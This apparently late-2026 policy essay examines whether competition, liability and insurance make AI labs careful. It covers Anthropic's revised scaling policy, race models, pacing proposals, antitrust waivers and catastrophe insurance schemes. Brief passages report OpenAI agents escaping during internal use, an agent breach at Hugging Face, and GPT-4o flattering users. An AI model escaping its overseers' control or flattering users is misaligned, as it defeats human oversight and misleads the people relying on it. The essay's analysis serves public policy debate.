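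Bonta also wants an injunction and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on either lawsuit by early December. An injunction could matter far more than the fines because it could set rules for how OpenAI runs its tests, which would make it a mandate for one company.

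## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy and voluntarily promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, mainly because a company that paused alone might be overtaken by less careful ones. If rivals competed on safety, a careful company would have little to fear from pausing.

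### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

The policy dealt with tail risks of catastrophe, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, so that a model able to help someone build a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's commitment to pause whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the promise in March 2025.

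Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic still promises in relation to its competitors. These promises apply mostly to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

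| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

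Anthropic has therefore made no promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless rival. In return, it now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself.

The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

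These are reasonable worries, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had also introduced the safeguards for its third level in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had become expensive. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Dario Amodei's view that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

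The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence against a charge of bad faith, but it also means that the promise was weaker than many readers thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the original simply as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready.

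### A race between two labs

A small game with invented numbers shows why a company might hesitate to be careful alone. Two labs each decide whether to test a new model fully or skip testing. Each cell lists our lab's profit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Our lab tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Our lab skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival tests, our lab earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. If the rival skips, our lab earns 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. The rival faces the same payoffs, so each lab earns more by skipping whatever the other does. Even if neither lab is reckless or stupid, both skip and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both tested.

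If buyers pay r more for a tested product, a lab that tests earns 3 + r if its rival tests and 1 + r if its rival skips. When r is more than 1, testing is better in both cases, and the market leads labs to test, as Zuckerberg says it will. At r = 0.5, both labs still skip testing. A fine of more than 1 for skipping would also lead both labs to test, and both would be better off if the law imposed it.

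Zuckerberg and Amodei can therefore both be right about different risks. A bank will pay a good deal for an agent that resists prompt injection, so r probably exceeds 1 for that risk, but it will pay almost nothing extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. For GPT-4o's flattery, r may have been negative, since users rated the worse behaviour higher.

Labs also compete repeatedly. Suppose two labs each release a model every year, and each will stop testing for good if it catches the other skipping tests. A lab that skips gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. It will keep testing if it values each year's profit at more than 50 per cent of the previous year's. If skipping takes two years to discover, that threshold rises to about 71 per cent. Quick detection therefore makes cooperation easier even without a law. But if a lab expects the next model to decide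 the race, the threat of later losses won't deter it from skipping tests.

### What a lead is worth

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with one winner. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

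Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must accept a safety level just below s − Δ. That gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, against (1 − e)s for letting the leader win. The leader is therefore secure as long as its own safety level is no higher than

s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can take only enough precautions for a 20 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, that chance rises to 50 per cent. Anthropic follows similar reasoning in its appendix, where it promises to wait only while it has a significant lead.

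More teams raise the risk of disaster because the front two are usually closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the risk averages 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Surprisingly, the paper also finds that knowledge can increase the danger. The two-team risk falls to 50 per cent when neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Teams that learn they are almost equally capable cut safety almost to nothing, and this outweighs the extra care a team takes when it learns it is far ahead.

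These alarming percentages depend on assuming that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that safety work always slows development, and that there are no customers, courts or regulators. The model effectively sets r to zero, so its results are not evidence against a large r. It is most useful for the kind of AI that worries Amodei, where being first might matter more than any sale.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield start from three ordinary incentives to make a safe product: buyers want it, victims can sue and regulators can punish. If these incentives worked well enough, AI companies would not need to cooperate. In a talk on the same subject, *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, Askell argued that they may be too weak, for instance because buyers know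 less than sellers. Competition could then push safety below the best level for society, she argued.

Their paper lists five changes that would make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to part of the game: labs could trust each other more, gain more when both test (the payoff of 3), lose less by testing alone (1), gain less by cheating (4), or suffer more when nobody tests (2). The paper assumes that companies respond to such changes but does not measure how large the changes would have to be. Askell later joined Anthropic, which risked the payoff of 1 by promising to test alone.

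### Did rivals copy the good practices?

Anthropic's reply is the race to the top. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described how the race's "market-like forces" work through recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Talented engineers are scarce, so this could raise r even where customers are indifferent.

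Safety frameworks did spread. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. But the British government was also urging developers to adopt them in 2023, as Anthropic noted at the time, so their spread cannot be credited to competition alone. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on these frameworks, and the law now requires some developers to have one. The frameworks have lasted better than the firmest promises in them. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

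Reports on new models have become common but less dependable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Stanford HAI also recorded a fall in developers' average transparency score in 2025, which suggests that competition has not steadily improved disclosure.

Filters against biological weapons are a better example for Amodei. To meet its own policy, Anthropic developed software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and it says some other companies have introduced similar filters. The filters protect people who aren't customers and occasionally inconvenience biologists who are, so customer demand is unlikely to explain them. Reputation, fear of liability and the companies' own concern may all have contributed.

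Outside testing has grown most recently. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had much the same access to new Claude models as employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI promised to match the arrangement. This was the quickest of the three imitations, but it followed the Hugging Face breach, which gave every developer its own reason to look more trustworthy.

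A company can win a race to the top and still be unsafe, as the Future of Life Institute's low grades for existential safety suggest. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standard is "still woefully inadequate" and that it draws rivals into the race for superintelligence by building ever stronger models to stay influential. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe how fast the others would have moved without it.

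### Why a firm that sells safety wants a limit

By September, Amodei no longer thought competition on safety was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

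Amodei proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside each frontier developer, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The second needed help from the US government, because developers could take time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage" only if their competitors slowed down too. In terms of the game, Amodei thinks r is below 1 for these risks. His view is some evidence, because Anthropic has more customers who care about safety than most companies do, but he also has an interest in rules that suit Anthropic.

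Some scientists at rival companies agreed with him. In July more than 1,100 people signed a statement that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The signers included Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, though Meta's chief executive soon argued nearly the opposite.

Inspection alone may not be enough. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a theoretical race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which both sides may prefer to pause but fear being the only one to do so. If cheating on a careful rival earned 2.5 in the game instead of 4, each lab would test as long as it was sure the other would, and evaluators could provide that assurance. While cheating earns 4, a lab that is certain its rival will test still gains by skipping its own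 tests, so evaluators help only if somebody acts on what they find. The article also notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, so someone would have to be inside to enforce a speed limit.

Agreements to slow down are legally risky under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. Courts condemn some deals between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering whether they did any good, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow development could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety discussions and said officials need not take part in them (Ingham). A more modest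 proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, is for the competition authorities to announce that they will weigh the merits of good-faith safety research before condemning it.

Zuckerberg's alternative needs no waiver, avoids collusion, and can start immediately. Each lab slows down when its own product requires it, as he says Meta did with Muse, and commits most of its computing power to serving people. "Meta has made this commitment and other labs can do this as well," he wrote, as quoted by Mathur. This works where r exceeds 1, but where r is smaller, each company would have to accept a loss that its rivals can turn into a gain.

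David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the case more bluntly. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that "you guys are the frontier" and could slow down without permission. He thought product liability and customers already rewarded them for trading some power for predictability. If the two companies are well ahead of everyone else, as he says, they have time to slow down. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, what matters is the gap between first and second place, and Anthropic and OpenAI are very close. They could use their joint lead over the others only if they agreed to slow down together, which the waiver is meant to allow.

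### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and governments, thinks the waiver would be worse than the problem. He said the leading labs want "to dictate the terms for everyone else". In the game, an agreement to test raises each lab's profit from 2 to 3, and price fixers also earn more by competing less. The public may gain from an agreement on testing, because it lowers the harm to third parties. An agreement to release better models less often would deprive customers of those models and might do little for safety. A waiver would have to allow agreements on testing but exclude agreements to slow releases, which is difficult when safety testing delays releases.

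Common standards can also shut out smaller firms. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion a year, and 10 per cent from one that earns $200 million. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of raising rivals' costs by having Anthropic accept evaluators voluntarily and then ask governments to impose them on its competitors. The evaluators' independence is also disputed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR has received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei.

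A post written on Anthropic's behalf and archived by The Code replies that the company tries to support rules that slow the leaders and exempt smaller competitors. Such rules would answer much of Gomez's complaint about cost. But if the smaller competitors are free to catch up, the leaders' advantage shrinks, and so does the time they have for safety work. The rules would eventually have to cover the smaller competitors too.

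Some people who distrust the waiver still don't want to leave safety to the market. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and for that reason does not want to give him so much power. The cartel objection is strongest against companies that write their own rules in private and weaker against a law that elected officials write for every frontier developer, the method Amodei himself called the most effective.

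### What has come of the proposal

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a joint standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies resisted the antitrust waiver, PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported. The government does not appear to have granted one by early December. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

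On 30 November Amodei asked for a law requiring risk assessments before a developer trains a frontier model or uses it internally, which would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. He also wants compulsory audits and embedded evaluators, and he wants the authorities to be able to stop training or release if a model is too dangerous for its safeguards. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

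Anthropic is already trying out its own 14-day wait, between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei would require of everyone. The company calls it a first step, and a trial might start short for practical reasons. Still, the difference roughly indicates how much more caution a developer will accept when its competitors have to accept it too.

The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, in addition to the dozens it moved in recent months. Anthropic has thus slowed down without a binding agreement or a law, even though it dropped its promise to pause. But it also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month, according to the Bulgarian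 news site Actualno.

Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters. This mildly supports Zuckerberg's side, but the shares had been trading for only about a week and were volatile. The essay also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software. That news sent several software firms' shares down and may have pleased Anthropic's investors more than the caution did.

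Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may improve the chances of a law, though Trump could veto it. Until one passes, Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait or restart training whenever it chooses, just as it was able to rewrite its 2023 promise.

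## Liability and insurance for catastrophic losses

Mark Zuckerberg's second reason for expecting AI companies to be careful was that they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Meta's own settlement with the states shows how large that liability can be. Liability matters to the market-supply argument because it can protect people who are not customers. In the first section's formula, it raises k, the share of harm to third parties that a firm bears. But a company can't pay more than its assets, and the losses that most worry Zuckerberg's critics are much larger than those assets.

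### Negligence and strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil explained the basic idea behind liability in an AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Drivers who had to pay for their cars' pollution would consider it when deciding whether to drive or walk to work, and a company that has to pay for the harm it causes should likewise weigh that harm before it acts.

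Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually call a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a $3 million precaution lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 10 to 5 per cent. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the company's expected liability from $10 million to $5 million, saving it a net $2 million. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing for an accident, so it spends $3 million to avoid an expected liability of $10 million. The company takes the precaution under either rule, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $5 million of expected losses, and the company has no reason to consider whether the product is worth that risk.

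Negligence also requires a court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and AI developers have no settled standard of care. Weil wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares building them with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which are already subject to strict liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, prefers negligence because it takes more account of benefits to others. If a model speeds up research in a thousand hospitals, its developer earns only a small part of what that is worth. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises the cost of insuring them by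 more than the extra safety is worth.

Customers often have weaker claims than strangers because they have signed a contract. Software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service, and courts have let these disclaimers stand while throwing out similar ones for physical products, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A business that pays $20,000 a year and loses $5 million through a fault can therefore recover at most $20,000. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, so competition has not yet produced a better general guarantee, but it has led several developers to promise to cover customers against claims that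 a model infringed someone's intellectual property.

### When the damage exceeds what the company has

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care, engages in too much risky activity and has too little reason to buy insurance.

Suppose a company can take a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $50 billion a year. But if the company could pay at most $1 trillion, the precaution reduces its expected liability payments under strict liability by only $5 billion a year, and it will spend no more than that.

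| Yearly cost of the precaution | Net gain to society | Net gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $47 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $30 billion | −$15 billion |
| $60 billion | −$10 billion | −$55 billion |

If the precaution costs $3 billion, the company takes it without a mandate, as Zuckerberg would expect, and if it costs $60 billion, nobody should take it. A mandate is useful when the precaution costs between $5 billion and $50 billion. A negligence rule narrows that range somewhat. If the company were sure that a court would hold it liable only if it skipped the precaution, it would spend up to $10 billion to avoid the whole 1 per cent risk of losing $1 trillion.

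The company has even less reason to limit the size of a disaster. A safeguard that reduced the loss from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, without making the disaster less likely, would be worth $80 billion a year to society but nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. Victims would also go uncompensated for most of their losses. Lawfare calls these two failures underdeterrence and undercompensation.

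Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit or judge it. A developer's owners and staff would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of liability, but only if they believe the danger is real. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, said in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that extinction is more than a very large loss because it destroys all future welfare. He expects existing institutions to spend too little on preventing it.

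### A sceptic of regulation agrees

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He opposes pauses and bans on AI development. In replies to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he doubted that AI will cause extinction, though he admitted people are vulnerable to an engineered bioweapon. He has announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

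Ball nevertheless thinks markets do badly at preventing catastrophes. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his example of a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Ball wrote that such an event might be "lights out" for any company, and that companies therefore have little incentive to spend real money today on avoiding it.

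Baker thinks "little incentive" goes too far and tries to measure the gap. He assumes that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and that claims above $400 billion make no difference to the company, since much of its value would vanish in a crisis. Society's expected loss is then $500 million, and the company's is $40 million. Early spending on safety does the most good, so he also assumes that each $20 million spent cuts the risk tenfold.

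On these assumptions, the company spends $13.3 million, more than a third of the ideal $35.2 million, even though it bears only 8 per cent of the loss. But its spending plus the remaining risk to society comes to $122 million, compared with $44 million at the ideal level. Baker allows that companies may spend less efficiently when a regulator makes them do it. If every extra dollar bought only half as much safety, the best rule would still reduce the total to about $62 million. So even a rule that makes spending less efficient can be worth having when the uncovered loss is this large and somebody has estimated the risk roughly correctly.

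### How insurance prices a rare event

Markets deal with tail risks through insurance. Diners learn nothing about a restaurant's gas line from eating there, but a fire insurer can send someone to inspect it. The premium has to cover expected claims plus the insurer's costs and profit, so a 1 per cent annual chance of a $100 million loss costs at least $1 million a year to insure. If the customer halves that chance and the insurer can verify it, the premium can fall by $500,000 a year, so the customer saves money every year even though the accident would probably never have happened anyway.

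Insurance also weakens customers' incentive to take care, since the insurer pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making customers pay the first part of each claim, inspecting them, and refusing claims from those who broke the policy's conditions.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance. In the $10 trillion example, full cover would cost at least $100 billion a year, while an uninsured company would expect to pay only $10 billion a year in damages, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid. The Institute for Law & AI therefore warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), its comment on a draft report for California's government, that insurance without liability will not make companies bear their costs.

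Insurers also struggle when many customers suffer a loss at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never get more than 130, so it needs only about $30 million in reserve on top of the expected claims. But suppose all 10,000 run the same AI model, and the danger is a single fault that hits them all at once. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer needs nearly $10 billion in reserve. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for risking that money, the premium for each business rises from about $10,000 to about $60,000.

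CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon describing the risk of catastrophic losses from AI as "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited what they would pay. The US government had to intervene before builders and airlines could get affordable cover again.

### Exclusions and new policies

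Since late 2025 many insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Much of what follows comes from a CSIS study funded by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a system of licensed AI auditors. W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentions AI in a complaint. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for US insurers made AI exclusions available to all of them. More than 60 insurers have applied to use exclusions, and by April state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Some insurers may never use them, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

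In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published an analysis comparing 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. It marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The association also found that generative AI failed three of the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can cover a risk. The largest possible loss was too big, and insurers could not see how customers were using AI. The size of a typical claim is also hard to predict. An airline's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over copyright claims.

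Insurance exclusions do not necessarily make AI less safe, because a business without cover pays for its own accidents and so has more reason to choose a careful developer, as long as it can afford the loss. But an exclusion applies equally to well-tested and untested agents, so it does not reward care.

Some companies now sell insurance for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI covers customers for up to $25 million against failures such as invented answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but customers must first meet its own safety standard, AIUC-1, which outside testers check every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, bought an AIUC policy in February. No law required AIUC to set the standard or ElevenLabs to meet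 it, so the policy is a small example of the market supplying safety without a mandate. More than 90 per cent of business insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey wanted cover for AI, so there may be many more customers.

The largest developers need far more cover than these insurers sell. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover by October 2025. That is a fifth of what Anthropic owes in its copyright settlement and less than 0.01 per cent of the loss in Ball's example. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can be sensible accounting, but it doesn't add outside money or an independent inspector.

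The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks over about twenty years. They may well be right about ordinary errors, since insurers will have thousands of claims to learn from. The market for catastrophic losses is harder to predict because insurers will have few past claims to guide them.

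### Would insurers make AI safer?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites cyber insurance as an encouraging precedent. Nervous insurers helped make it standard to require a second proof of identity besides the password (multi-factor authentication).

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw the opposite lesson from the same market, cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping insurers would identify the best defences and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might record that a company used multi-factor authentication but miss the old accounts where nobody had switched it on. In 2019 and 2020 a wave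 of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised them.

Schwarcz and Wolff attribute cyber insurance's limited effect on security to poor data, expensive inspections and competition. An insurer that spends heavily on examining customers has to charge more than a rival that does not. Some insurers also avoided collecting details of an attack in case the victims' lawyers obtained them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI harder still, since it changes quickly and even its developers disagree about how to secure it. They conclude that only rules imposed in advance, such as compulsory incident reports and audits, are likely to change much.

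Cristian Trout replied in January in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He now works for AIUC but says he did the research before joining. Trout says that cyber insurers have since improved, and that many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of sending a yearly form. He argues that AI should be easier to examine than a nuclear reactor was, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails. He also argues that crude premiums still do some good. If a developer pays more as it deploys more models, it has a reason to slow down, even if it gets no discount for extra care.

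Trout's most useful argument comes from fire insurance. Suppose a firebreak costs $3,000 and saves the homeowner $2,000 in expected damage and the neighbours another $2,000. The owner will not build it, but an insurer that covers the whole street will pay for it because it saves the insurer $4,000. The same reasoning could apply to safety research. In the earlier example, where a $10 million method was worth $4 million to each of five AI firms, one company insuring all five against accidents would have reason to pay for the method.

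Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, develops this into a general test. Insurance reduces harm when companies had too little reason to take care before they were insured and the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout finds the most room for improvement with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less with small risks and products that hurt their own buyers, because the market already disciplines those. His view is close to Zuckerberg's claim about small risks and harm to buyers, but contradicts it about catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

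Some historical evidence supports Trout. After US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government estimate was one per 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure right to within a factor of ten, though there have been few serious accidents to check it against. Like cyber insurers, nuclear insurers had very little data, but their estimate was still better than the government's.

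But neither industry shows what an unregulated market would do, because a law had made employers pay for injuries and reactors needed a federal licence. Trout accepts this. He wants a specialised insurer to cover all the major AI developers, because competing insurers would underprice risk to win customers and leave safety research to each other. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unless policymakers intervene. Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with Trout less than the titles suggest, since they are describing the market that exists by default and he is describing one he would like a law to create.

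### Repairs that need a law

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make companies pay for losses beyond their means. They differ mainly in when the company pays.

| Proposal | When the developer pays | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a smaller accident | A change in the rules on damages, but no duty beforehand |
| Shared residual liability | After a catastrophe at any developer | A law binding every frontier developer |
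| Compulsory insurance | Every year, in premiums | A legal duty to buy cover |
| Government indemnity | Every year, in fees | A legal duty to join and an agency to set the fees |
| Catastrophe bonds | Every year, in interest | Only willing companies, in principle |

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants liability to be the main tool rather than a stopgap until regulation arrives. To address the judgment-proof problem, he would make companies pay punitive damages, a penalty on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose the carelessness behind the 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion loss also causes a smaller accident in one year in five. The $9 trillion that the company could never pay is an expected loss of $90 billion a year, so a court would have to charge it $450 billion for each smaller accident. If the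 precaution halves both chances, the company saves $45 billion a year in expected punitive damages and $5 billion in ordinary ones. The total of $50 billion equals the precaution's yearly value to society.

The method fails if disasters come without warning. If smaller accidents happen only once in twenty years, the penalty would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than the company has. US courts are also wary of punitive damages that are ten or more times the compensation, although they sometimes count the harm that could have happened. The method also depends on someone suing. The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue. Weil also acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone does not fund safety research that everyone can use.

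Another proposal would make all frontier developers jointly liable for whatever the one at fault cannot pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It copies the state associations through which US insurers cover the debts of a failed competitor. If five developers could each pay $1 trillion, the victims of a $10 trillion disaster would recover half their losses. The careless developer would still gain only $5 billion from the precaution, but the other four would together gain $20 billion and so have reason to insist on it. No company would volunteer for this, since it could lose everything through a rival's mistake.

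### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent for compulsory insurance. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price utilities could afford, so Congress created a layered system. Each operator carries private insurance up to a limit. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second fund, and the federal government backs both layers. The act guarantees some compensation, but it also caps what operators can owe. Congress has extended it to 2065.

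The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies insure themselves on this model. A report in July by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI outlined an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. A $30 billion fund would pay only 0.3 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. The benefit would have to come mostly from insurers protecting their money, such as by inspecting developers and refusing to cover the worst. The insurer would then choose the safety measures, which should appeal to people who distrust regulators, but the law would still require developers to have insurance.

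CSIS points out that the US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. A law would have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies it. Otherwise companies could spend years in court over whether the fund should pay.

Trout would first let developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. This needs no mandate if they join willingly, and insurance is already exempt from much of US competition law. If developers refused, he would require them to insure against catastrophes and forbid them from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

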